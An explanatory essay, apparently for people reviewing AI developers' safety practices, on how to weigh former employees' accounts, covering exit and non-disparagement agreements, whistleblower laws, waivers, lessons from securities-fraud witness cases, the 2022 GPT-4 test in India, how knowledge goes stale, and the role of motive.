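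The pseudonymous writer Gwern asserts in *Is OpenAI OK?* that in July 2025 OpenAI could still bar people from ever selling their vested equity, but gives no source. The equal treatment promised in 2024 was a company policy, and CNBC's account of it doesn't mention a promise to let every individual sell. A reviewer should ask for the current terms, including who can exclude a seller and on what grounds. This will matter less if OpenAI goes public, since shareholders could then normally sell on the open market after any initial restrictions ended. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but some reports suggested it might wait until 2027.

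### Other developers

The contract drafter who spoke to Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some of the company's standard severance agreements had included them. He said that the company had stopped the practice, that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

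Severance is usually extra money a company offers a departing employee. Someone who refuses a severance agreement gives up that money, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away what people had already earned. But both companies' agreements could keep criticism from the public, and McCandlish conceded that some of Anthropic's had been unclear about whether people could reveal that the agreements existed.

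That October, Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so a reviewer should check that the promise is in the version now in force. The promise covers only safety concerns, so a former employee might want to know whether Anthropic would count a complaint about, say, its military contracts as one.

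Companies sometimes enforce non-disparagement agreements, as Meta did against a former director. Much less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind and xAI. The right-to-warn signatories asked all developers to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, but a company that did so could still keep its confidentiality agreements.

### What the law protects

Some laws override these contracts, so a former employee can sometimes speak without the developer's consent. Most of these laws protect reports to a public authority and offer little protection to someone who wants to talk to a private auditor.

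The broadest American protection for people who disclose trade secrets is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016. It gives any "individual", including a former employee, immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", so the immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. The provision also doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, which a company might bring instead.

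This immunity does not cover disclosures to a private reviewer who is not a lawyer. Disclosures to a lawyer on the review team might be covered, because the statute does not specify whose attorney must receive the secret. Even then, the purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation, and a general review of safety culture would not meet that test. A former employee is safer taking a sensitive document to their own lawyer first and asking what they may pass on.

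Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects former staff and applies to both private and listed companies. Someone who believed that a developer had misled investors about its safety tests could rely on it, but only when communicating with the SEC.

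OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in a complaint to the SEC in July 2024. According to Warren's letter, they alleged that the company's agreements:

- contained non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before anyone disclosed confidential information to federal authorities;
- made people keep the agreements themselves confidential; and
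- required employees to waive the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

These were only allegations. OpenAI told the senators that its employee handbook made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employee's agreement conflicted. A reviewer should ask every developer the same question, especially about former staff, who may still have the agreement but not the handbook.

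California's SB 53 was the first law in this group written for frontier AI. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could read this definition to include most of the information security staff, or only a small part of the safety team. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

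It is unclear whether SB 53 protects people who have left, because section 1107.1 does not mention them. Someone who signed exit papers while employed could argue that a clause blocking reports was unlawful from the start. The developer could answer that a person who left a year ago is no longer an employee with any responsibilities. Until a court or the legislature settles this, people are probably better protected if they report before they leave.

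SB 53 has also widened an older protection in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which lets all employees report suspected violations of law to a government agency or to a public body conducting an inquiry. LawAI points out that large developers now break the law if they fail to follow their own safety framework or publish materially false statements about it. An employee who reports a skipped test may therefore be reporting an illegal act. The change should also help former staff who rely on the federal trade-secret immunity, because that immunity depends on a suspected violation.

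Legislators left private reviewers and contractors out of the whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts protected more kinds of workers, and that the final version removed a reference to third-party auditing of developers' safety plans. LawAI adds that the law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, and that the maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000 per violation.

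A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would settle whether former staff are protected. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, states that the bill would protect disclosures by current and former AI employees. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and win double back pay if the company retaliated, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, which does not list private reviewers as recipients. By mid-2025, 22 groups had written in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also from Grassley's office. But in June 2026 the bill was still in committee and had not moved since its introduction in May 2025.

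European law is clearer about people who have left. Article 4 of Directive 2019/1937 extends protection to those who report information they acquired in a work relationship "which has since ended". Under Article 21, they do not violate a duty of confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Article 24 prevents an employer from removing these rights by contract. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act, and was scheduled to take effect on 2 August 2026. A former employee who knew that a developer had not carried out a model evaluation required by the act could then report it to an authority with these protections.

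The directive protects reports made through a company's internal channel, reports to an authority and, in some circumstances, public disclosures. A company may appoint an outside firm to run its internal channel, so a private reviewer with that role could receive a protected report, but an ordinary auditor could not. The directive takes effect through each member state's law, and a former employee of a San Francisco office would need legal advice on whether any of those laws applied to them.

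| Law or rule | Former staff covered? | Report to an authority | Talking to a private reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Yes | Protected if confidential and about a suspected violation of law | Not protected, with a possible exception for a lawyer |
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Yes | Protected for possible securities violations, to the SEC only | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear | Protected for covered employees | Not protected |
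| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Yes | Would be protected | Not among the listed recipients |
| EU Directive 2019/1937, with the AI Act | Yes | Protected for breaches of EU law | Not protected, unless the reviewer runs the company's reporting channel |

This gap is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who wrote that the company objected to how he communicated with METR. METR is a private evaluator, so SB 53 would not have protected those conversations on their own, even while he was an employee. Any other protection would depend on what he said and whether he also told anyone on the law's list.

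Legislative inquiries can compel people to testify, and a private contract generally does not excuse a witness from answering a subpoena. This may be one reason a former employee would prefer to be subpoenaed. A private reviewer cannot compel testimony and needs the developer's permission.

### Obtaining a waiver

The reviewer should first ask each former employee which agreements they signed and when. These may include a confidentiality agreement from the first week, an exit or severance agreement, equity documents and perhaps a legal settlement. The equity documents are easy to forget, but OpenAI's threats depended on them. Former employees often have no copies, so the reviewer should ask the developer for its standard forms from each year. The reviewer should also tell them that they don't have to answer if an agreement forbids them from revealing that it exists.

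Next, the reviewer should ask the company for a written waiver. It should name the review and the organisation carrying it out, identify the agreements it suspends, and state which subjects the person may discuss. In it, the company should promise not to sue, cancel equity or exclude anyone from a share sale because of what they tell the reviewer. Someone with clear authority to bind the company should sign it, which would avoid one of the doubts Mowshowitz raised about OpenAI's release. The waiver should also be irrevocable for statements people have already made.

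If a waiver names one former employee, the company learns who is talking to the reviewer. It is better for the waiver to cover everyone who worked on safety, security or model releases between two dates, so that former staff can decide in private whether to come forward. OpenAI's message of May 2024 is a precedent for releasing many people at once, but it concerned limits on criticism, and a review would also need a release from confidentiality.

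The developer will want to keep some subjects off limits, often with good reason. A reviewer rarely needs to know how to exploit a security flaw, what a new training method involves or what the company's lawyers advised. The reviewer should agree to these limits in advance and have them described as narrowly as possible. For example, William Saunders claimed that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. If all of "security" were off limits, nobody could ask him about this, but if the limit covered only the technical details of the flaws, he could still say which systems he meant, how many people had access and when he last saw the problem.

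Some of the confidential information a former employee holds belongs to parties other than the developer. A customer may have its own confidentiality agreement with the developer, and only a government can release someone from a duty to protect classified information. Alex Turner's complaint about Google's Pentagon contract could raise both problems.

During the interview, the reviewer should record each question that a witness declines to answer and the reason they give, because different reasons call for different next steps.

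| Reason for not answering | What to record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement forbids it and the waiver does not cover it | The agreement and the subject | Ask the developer to widen the waiver or provide the record itself |
| The subject is closed | The question as asked | Look for a narrower question that avoids the secret |
| The information belongs to someone else | The owner, if the witness may name it | Ask the owner for permission |
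| The witness wants to protect a colleague | The reason, without the name | Look for a document that shows the same fact |
| The witness does not know | The limit of their knowledge | Ask who would know |
| The witness gives no reason | That they gave none | Offer time to consult a lawyer, then ask again |

The developer may refuse to give any waiver. A cautious lawyer might refuse out of habit or from a real fear of leaks, so a refusal alone is not evidence that the developer has something to hide. The reviewer can propose a narrower waiver, such as one limited to the dates of tests and the names of the people who approved a release. If the developer refuses that too, the finding should say so, because such facts would rarely help an attacker or a competitor.

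### Reading a vague answer

Without a waiver, a former employee's account could be vague because of confidentiality or because they have little direct knowledge. Someone who says that testing was "rushed" may have seen the schedule but be forbidden to quote it, or may only have heard a complaint over lunch.

Kokotajlo's June 2024 complaint about GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing shows how misleading vague wording can be. It sounded like hearsay, and Microsoft denied it. According to Warren's letter, Microsoft later reversed its denial and admitted that it had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. The complaint was substantially right, but the admission does not show whether Kokotajlo had worded it loosely because of a contract or because he had heard the story from colleagues.

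A waiver helps to show whether a former employee's account is vague because of a legal restriction or because they don't know the details. It frees those who know the details to give them. As an invented example, suppose that 100 former employees give vague accounts and half of them have first-hand details. After a waiver, 40 of those 50 describe what they saw. Of the 60 who remain vague, 10 know more than they are saying, so the chance that a vague witness has undisclosed details has fallen from one in two to one in six.

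Even with a waiver, former employees may leave out details. Some won't trust the waiver, others will be protecting a friend who still works at the company, and a few will have forgotten. The reviewer should ask about these possibilities before concluding that a witness has no details. A specific answer may be false, but it gives the reviewer a model, a date or a document to check.

If the developer won't grant a waiver, the reviewer can compare the account with established facts. Mowshowitz did this with an article that two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote for The Economist in May 2024. It left out specific events that he was confident had influenced the board's decision to dismiss Altman, so he concluded that the two were holding back. A reviewer can make the same comparison for a former employee. If she wrote the report on a test but describes the test only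 in general terms, she is probably withholding details, since she must once have known them. If there is no sign that she worked on the test, she may not know the details, and the reviewer should ask what her job allowed her to see.

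## What the person saw, and when

A waiver frees a former employee to give details, but it doesn't show that they were in a position to know them. For each statement, the reviewer should establish four things:

1. the post the person held when the event took place;
2. whether that post would have shown them the fact;
3. whether they saw it themselves or heard it from someone else; and
4. how the date of the event compares with their last day of access, after which they could no longer see the developer's internal systems, documents and meetings.

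American courts have asked similar questions for more than 25 years in securities cases, where investors often rely on former employees of the company they are suing. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) advises investors' lawyers to explain each confidential witness's role, when the witness learned the information, how they had access to it, and whether they knew it first-hand or second-hand.

### Former employees in securities cases

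A safety reviewer without access to a developer's systems is in much the same position as investors who sue a company for misleading them. The investors usually have few of the company's internal records when they file. Since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, their complaint has also had to set out particular facts, including facts that support a "strong inference" that executives knew a statement was false or were reckless about it. If it doesn't, the judge dismisses the case, normally before the investors can demand any documents. Their lawyers therefore look for former employees, many of whom don't want to be named.

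In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), investors in the clothing retailer AnnTaylor alleged that its executives had hidden a growing quantity of old, nearly worthless inventory by leaving it in warehouses at full value. Some of their information came from unnamed people, and the trial judge dismissed the case partly for that reason. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, disagreed and held that investors need not name a source if other facts, such as documents, adequately support the allegation. Investors who do depend on the source can still leave the person unnamed if they describe the source's job in enough detail to make it probable that "a person in the position occupied by the source would possess the information alleged".

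The judges reasoned that forcing investors to name sources could deter informants or expose them to retaliation. They did not decide whether these investors had described their sources well enough, and sent that question back to the trial court.

A reviewer can withhold a witness's name and still tell readers what she was in a position to know, for example that she ran biological-risk evaluations from 2024 to 2025. Axios told readers much less about its two dozen sources in its November 2026 report. If the witness worked on a team of four, her role and dates might identify her, so the reviewer would have to describe her more loosely and accept that readers will give her account less weight.

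The Ninth Circuit's *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc Corp* (2009) shows how judges apply the test. Digimarc made secure identity documents, and had admitted accounting errors that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 million. Investors who sued had to show that its executives did this intentionally or with deliberate recklessness. They alleged, among other things, that the company had wrongly "capitalised" payroll costs, that is, recorded them as an asset and spread them over several years, which makes current profits look higher. Their case covered April 2003 to July 2004 and drew on six confidential witnesses.

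| Witness's post | One of their claims | The court's difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Director of IT in the identity-documents unit | A former controller said the finance chief had ordered her to make last-minute entries | Hearsay, with no details of the entries |
| IT employee | A manager told the witness to remove supervisors' approval from the time-recording software | First-hand, but there could be an innocent explanation |
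| Financial analyst | The unit's president told staff to shift hours to projects whose costs could be capitalised | Passed on through several people, with no projects or employees named |
| Human resources manager until 2002 | Senior finance staff decided what to capitalise | Left before the period and had no first-hand knowledge of finance |
| The unit's controller until mid-2002 | Staff were reassigning hours improperly in 2003 | Left before the period and heard it from people still there |
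| Vice president of supply chain management until early 2005 | The finance chief "had to have known" about the manipulation of inventory | A conclusion about what someone else knew |

The court accepted that the investors had described all six jobs in ample detail. It still upheld the dismissal, because most of the claims were not based on reliable personal knowledge and the others showed only disagreement within the company over its accounting.

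The former controller is probably the most instructive witness for a reviewer of AI companies. Few people probably knew more about how the unit kept its books in early 2002, but the investors needed to know what happened in 2003. A safety researcher who left in 2024 has the same problem when describing a 2026 launch they heard about from friends. The human resources manager would have been a poor witness on accounting even if they had stayed longer, much as a recruiter at an AI developer would be on the quality of its cyber evaluations.

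The judges treated hearsay as a possible sign of unreliability and weighed it alongside the amount of detail, the number of sources, the plausibility of the story and any corroboration. These factors come from the First Circuit's 2002 *Cabletron* decision (reproduced on Justia), which adopted a test similar to the one in *Novak*. If the financial analyst had named one project and one employee, the lawyers would have had something to check.

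The IT employee's claim deserves more weight in a safety review than it got in court. The employee reported first-hand that someone had removed a control, but the claim failed because giving finance staff access to a payroll system did not imply fraud. Reviewers seldom need to prove fraud. If a former engineer at an AI developer said that a manager had told her to remove a required sign-off from the release software, a reviewer could make a finding about the missing sign-off without establishing the manager's motive. Reviewers can therefore use the part of the securities test about knowledge, and mostly don't need the part about state of mind.

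### The Boeing witness

In the Digimarc case, the judges at least knew what the witnesses were supposed to have said. In the Seventh Circuit case *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. The Boeing Company* (2013), a witness disowned almost all of his account.

Boeing's 787-8 Dreamliner failed a wing test in April 2009 and another in May. Executives continued to predict a first flight in June, then cancelled it on 23 June, and Boeing's share price fell by more than 10 per cent in two days. Investors sued. The judge dismissed their first detailed complaint because they had not shown that the executives knew the June date was unrealistic. In the next version, their lawyers cited a confidential source, whom they described as a senior Boeing engineer with direct access to the test files and to messages warning the executives of a possible delay. The judge let the case continue because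 of that description.

The source, Bishnujee Singh, had worked for one of Boeing's contractors but never for Boeing itself. He testified that his job concerned a later model, the 787-9. He denied having seen the test results or the messages, along with virtually everything else that the lawyers' investigator had attributed to him. The lead engineer of Singh's team testified that Boeing restricted the results to people who needed them for their work. The lead engineer himself did not have access to the 787-8 files.

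The investigator had already noticed that the names Singh gave for his superiors didn't match what she could learn about Boeing's chain of command. None of the lawyers spoke to Singh until six months after they had filed the complaint that relied on him. According to Morgan Lewis' *Robbins Geller Sanctioned Over Use of False Witness in Case Against Boeing* (2014), he had told Robbins Geller before the case began that he no longer wished to cooperate. In August 2014 a judge sanctioned the firm for failing to investigate.

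Nobody established who was at fault. Singh may have lied to the investigator or in his testimony, or the investigator may have misunderstood or misreported him. The investors argued that he changed his story to stay on good terms with Boeing. The appeals court asked why he would not have cared about that in the first interview. One possible answer is that people speak more freely when they expect to remain anonymous, but the evidence about restricted access made the original story improbable.

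A reviewer should take the few hours needed to speak to the witness directly, write down each claim, and have the witness correct and approve the wording. Employment dates, job titles and managers' names are easy to confirm, and a mistake in them is a reason to check everything else more closely. The reviewer should also ask who employed the witness, because contractors do some of the work at AI developers and may know a good deal about one project but almost nothing about the rest of the company.

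Courts differ in how far they trust unnamed insiders. *Who's Behind Door Number One?* describes some courts that completely disregard confidential sources and others that let a case proceed if the investors describe the source adequately. The Seventh Circuit warned in an earlier case, quoted in Mondaq's *The Fact Pattern Behind The Boeing Class Action Grounding*, that such sources might be lying, or that "perhaps they don't even exist". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit still expected confidential witnesses to be reliable and to have personal knowledge, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit rejects securities claims, viewing confidential witness allegations with skepticism*.

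The sceptics' doubts make sense for a judge who has only a complaint written by one side's lawyers. They apply less to a reviewer who has met the witness and seen proof of employment. Readers of the final review, like the judge, have done neither, so the reviewer should tell them what checks the witness passed.

### Applying the test at an AI developer

A job title is only a rough guide to what someone could see. The Dreamliner engineers show that two people in the same company, working on similar aircraft, could have access to different files. A reviewer should ask which systems the witness could log in to, what meetings they attended and what reports they received, then compare the answers with the developer's access records. William Saunders, for example, would have known from his job on OpenAI's technical staff what he could access himself, but his estimate that hundreds of engineers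 could have stolen GPT-4 depends on what he knew about other people's access.

Access may also end well before employment does. Ilya Sutskever reportedly lost access to his team's work about six months before he left OpenAI. Someone who changes teams may lose access to the old team's documents on the day of the move. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and lost access at each company on a different date, so his September 2026 comparison of the two relied on older knowledge of OpenAI than of Anthropic.

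The reviewer should ask how the witness learned each fact and trace it to its source. "We all knew the test had failed" could mean that the witness read the result, attended a meeting where someone presented it, or heard a colleague joke about it. If she read the result, the reviewer can look for the document. If she heard about it from a colleague, the reviewer can ask to speak to that colleague.

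### GPT-4 in India

The most thoroughly discussed incident in the public record is an early test of GPT-4 in India. The basic facts took years to establish, and the people who described the test had very different views of what happened.

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board and agreed capability thresholds that would trigger a review by the board before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft described the board in a document that it appears to have produced for the British government's AI safety summit. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing without the board's approval.

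Signs of a test were public by February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently used Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, months before it became notorious in the United States. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That may be accurate about 2020, but readers can't tell from it which model Indian users were using in 2022.

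In the same document, Microsoft also says it had used the review process "with respect to several frontier models, including GPT-4". AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates what seems to be the same document to 26 October 2023. Microsoft's statement may well be true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the India test or before a different launch. But the statement doesn't give a date for the review, and a reader would assume that the review came before any member of the public used the model. Dates need to be checked as carefully in a developer's statements as in those of its critics.

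Daniel Kokotajlo complained about the test in June 2024, citing what other employees believed. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied to the New York Times that the India tests had involved GPT-4, but the company later reversed that denial.

Sources differ on when Microsoft confirmed what it had first denied. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the confirmation after a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. But Senator Warren's office mentioned it in a letter to Sam Altman in August 2024, so Microsoft must have reversed its denial within about two months. It may have confirmed the facts again in 2026.

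According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, but nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff outside the leadership, but a reviewer would want to know who gave it and to whom. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

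Rosie Campbell testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after it disbanded her AGI Readiness team. She was called as a witness by lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owns a competitor. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable goals and wanted $150 billion in damages paid to its charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

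Campbell said the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The incident is therefore better evidence of an unreliable procedure than of harm to users.

Under cross-examination, she conceded that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI. She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. "Speculative" was a fair description, because she saw little or nothing of practice inside xAI in her job at OpenAI. Her comparison favors OpenAI, but it has the same weakness as much of the criticism, which also goes beyond what the person saw firsthand.

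The incident can now be checked source by source.

| Source | Position at the time | Basis of knowledge | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Joined OpenAI's governance staff in 2022 | Cited other employees' belief | A lead, which proved substantially right |
| Microsoft | Ran the test | Its own records | Establishes that the test took place without approval |
| McCauley | Member of OpenAI's board of directors | Someone told her after a board meeting | What the directors knew and when |
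| Campbell | Employee at OpenAI, later on its AGI Readiness team | Not clear from press reports | Why a safety employee thought the missed review mattered |

Microsoft's admission is the strongest evidence, since the company was in a position to know and had initially denied the claim. Campbell worked at OpenAI when the test took place, but TechCrunch does not report whether she saw the safety board's records, took part in the response or heard about the test from colleagues. The press reports also don't make clear which team she was on in 2022. A reviewer who needed more than the admission could look for someone who sat on the safety board that year, since they would know what Microsoft submitted and when.

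Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the reporting. TechCrunch reports that Campbell conceded that funding was probably necessary, while Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, quotes her as saying that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may have been answering two different questions. Piedmont Exedra also reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, although the company had confirmed in May 2024 that it had already done so. Campbell or the reporter may have conflated two events. A reviewer should use the court transcript for anything that depends on her wording or dates.

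The India test, which Microsoft ran, was separate from Altman's alleged attempt to skip the safety board, though the two are also easy to confuse. Mira Murati described the alleged attempt in her deposition. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review. Murati and the lawyers may have been describing the same release.

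David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofit governance. He said a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a release like the one the lawyers described, but he assumed they would prove the facts. His testimony could help a reviewer judge how serious a missed review would be, but it is not evidence that one was missed.

The India incident supports the narrow finding that Microsoft exposed users to GPT-4 in 2022 before the joint safety board had approved it. It doesn't show that OpenAI released an unreviewed model, or whether either company would do the same now.

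### How knowledge ages

A former employee's description of how a company works can become outdated the day after they leave, but an accurate account of a past event stays accurate. If Microsoft skipped a review in 2022, that will still be true in 2032, though by then people may remember it less well and someone may have deleted the records.

Staffing changes fast. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness in February 2026, according to TechCrunch. Someone who left in 2024 can explain how the company prepared for dangerous capabilities then, but has not seen how it does so under Scandinaro. Campbell also worried that the directors who joined OpenAI's board after Altman's return in November 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. A reviewer would need to check who has since joined or left before applying that concern to the current board.

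A team's share of computing power can change even faster. Kahn's sources said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, so Jan Leike's May 2024 complaint covered only the few budget periods he mentioned. A safeguard can change overnight when an engineer fixes a fault or switches off a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

Framework text changes less often, but the date of each revision is public. OpenAI's policy was still in progress in October 2023, when Microsoft mentioned it in its summit document. OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a revised version in April 2025. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, revised it in October 2024 and rewrote it in February 2026, with smaller changes in between.

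Someone with a perfect memory can therefore give a wrong answer about the current framework. A person who left OpenAI at the end of 2024 might correctly remember that the framework required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but that requirement had been dropped by May 2025. The error can also make a company look worse than it is. Someone who left Anthropic in the summer of 2024 might remember that its policy contained no promise about non-disparagement agreements, but the company added one that October.

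The reviewer should compare what the witness remembers with the version of the framework in force on their last day of access, and then with the current version. A difference from the earlier version casts doubt on the witness's memory, but a difference from the current one may only mean that the company has since revised the framework. The reviewer should check for changes in practice separately, because a team can keep running a test that the framework no longer requires, or stop running one that it still requires.

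Incentives and leadership habits usually last longer. Much of the testimony about Altman in Musk's lawsuit concerned 2022 and 2023. Murati said she was concerned that he told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman rejected the attacks on his character and testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He was still chief executive in 2026, so accounts of how he shared information three years earlier remain more relevant than a staff list of the same age.

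Former employees' accounts describe the past, and people sometimes change after a crisis as serious as Altman's dismissal. Incentives can also change on a particular date. Piedmont Exedra mentions a 2025 restructuring that altered Microsoft's financial stake in OpenAI. A reviewer should look for events such as a change of ownership, a stock market listing, a new chief executive or a new bonus scheme, and treat accounts of motives that predate them with more caution.

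The following intervals are rough, and a single decision can shorten any of them.

| Subject of the account | How long it usually stays current | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| A particular test, launch or decision | Indefinitely | The original log, approval or message |
| A safeguard | Weeks or months | Change history and the latest test of the safeguard |
| A team's share of computing power | About a quarter | Usage figures by team and date |
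| Staffing and reporting lines | Months | Dated staff lists |
| Framework text | Until the next revision | Every version, with dates |
| Financial incentives | Often years | Bonus rules, ownership and investment terms |
| Leadership habits | Often as long as the same leaders remain | Recent decisions of the same kind |

The same time gaps affect favourable accounts. Calvin French-Owen's remark that many people at OpenAI worked on safety described the company up to the summer of 2025, so the company can't use it as evidence of its staffing a year later. By contrast, David Robinson's knowledge of OpenAI was probably very recent when his essay appeared in October 2026.

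### Using an old account

An old account can establish a past practice if the witness had first-hand knowledge of it. The reviewer must also ask the developer what has changed since, when it changed, and what the evidence is.

Suppose a former engineer, who left an AI company in March 2025, tells a reviewer in October 2026 that any product manager could release a model without the safety team's approval. She had used the release software herself and had seen this happen twice. Her account is good evidence about early 2025, but the reviewer can't write that product managers "can" bypass the safety team, because the engineer doesn't know what the software has allowed in the 19 months since she left.

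The reviewer should ask the developer about the weakness, without identifying the former employee if possible. The developer might reply that it fixed the weakness in June 2025, and produce the dated software change and a recent test in which the system blocked an unapproved release. The reviewer would then report that the weakness existed until the developer fixed it in June 2025. If the developer says it fixed the weakness but can't produce any record, the reviewer should report the past weakness and describe the fix as unverified.

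If the developer admits that nothing has changed, the old account and the admission together describe the present, though the reviewer should still test the software. If the developer denies that managers ever had this power, the dispute is about early 2025, and the release logs from that period should settle it. If the developer won't answer, the reviewer should report what the witness saw and state that the current position is unknown. TechCrunch, which couldn't compel an answer, got none when it asked OpenAI about its current approach to aligning AGI.

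Under this rule, a developer can't dismiss an account merely because it is old, and a critic can't treat an old fault as permanent. An account's age is a reason to ask for newer evidence, which usually only the developer has.

Old practice can matter even when the developer has since corrected it. For example, someone could have copied a model before the company fixed a security flaw. A company that did not run a test it promised in its framework broke that promise, whatever it did later. The date of a fix can also be informative, because a developer that closed a gap within days of an employee's warning handled it better than one that waited until a reporter called.

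For the India test, the reviewer should ask both Microsoft and OpenAI whether the joint safety board still exists, who can now start a test on members of the public, and whether software prevents them from doing so without approval. For each of the last ten models that Microsoft received from OpenAI, the reviewer could then compare the date the responsible board approved it with the date someone outside the companies first used it. Small trials in a single country should count, since Indian users got access to GPT-4 through one.

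## Grievance, money and new employers

A former employee may have seen everything they describe and still have a reason to slant their account. They may be angry about a dismissal, own shares in the company, or work for its main competitor. These facts help explain why someone speaks, but they don't settle whether what the person says is true. People often treat them as if they do, pointing out that a critic was fired or that a defender stands to make money.

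### When motive matters

A source's motive hardly matters when a claim is specific and a reviewer can check it. Suppose a dismissed engineer says that her employer released a model in March without the biological-risk tests it had promised. However sincere or angry she is, she is wrong if the company can produce complete test logs from February, and probably right if it has no record of any tests.

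A record that supports a claim can make the source's grievance matter much less. In an invented example, a reviewer gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true if it comes from an angry former employee and 80 per cent if it comes from a neutral one. The reviewer then finds a supporting log of a kind that would turn up for 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the angry employee's claim now has a 95 per cent chance of being true and the neutral employee's almost 99 per cent, so the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 4.

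Motive matters much more for judgements. When David Robinson calls OpenAI's culture broken, or Calvin French-Owen says that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing, listeners have to rely partly on the speaker's fairness.

Grievance also affects what a person leaves out. An aggrieved employee can mislead people without saying anything false, by describing two launches that went badly and none of the ten that went well. An admirer can mislead them by leaving out the bad launches. The reviewer can correct for this by choosing the sample. If a witness says managers rushed the tests for two launches, the reviewer should look at every launch that year.

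The hardest claims to assess are specific but can't be checked, such as what a manager said in a meeting where nobody took notes. Because the reviewer has little evidence besides the witness's account, the witness's motive deserves a closer look, and the finding should state that the claim depends on one person's word.

People who accept a loss in order to speak are more likely to be sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected that refusing could cost him most of his wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his criticism, but sincere people can be wrong, and it is not evidence of how many safety researchers had left.

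### Figures on motive and success

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker looked at whistleblowers' motives in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. They chose cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and typically spent one and a half to three hours on each, using interviews and press reports where they could.

At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. At least 33 per cent had a grudge, and Beri and Baker could not tell whether another 30 per cent did. Money was a motive in 27 per cent of cases. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, which included unjust dismissal for 20 to 30 per cent.

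Of the 30 whistleblowers, 26 had a moral motive and ten had a grudge, so at least six had both. A reviewer who learns that a witness has a grudge therefore shouldn't assume it was the witness's only motive for coming forward.

The figure for moral motives may be somewhat too high, since whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as altruistic. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's versions of each case. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they could receive a share of any money recovered. That study has the same weakness if it relied on the whistleblowers' own accounts.

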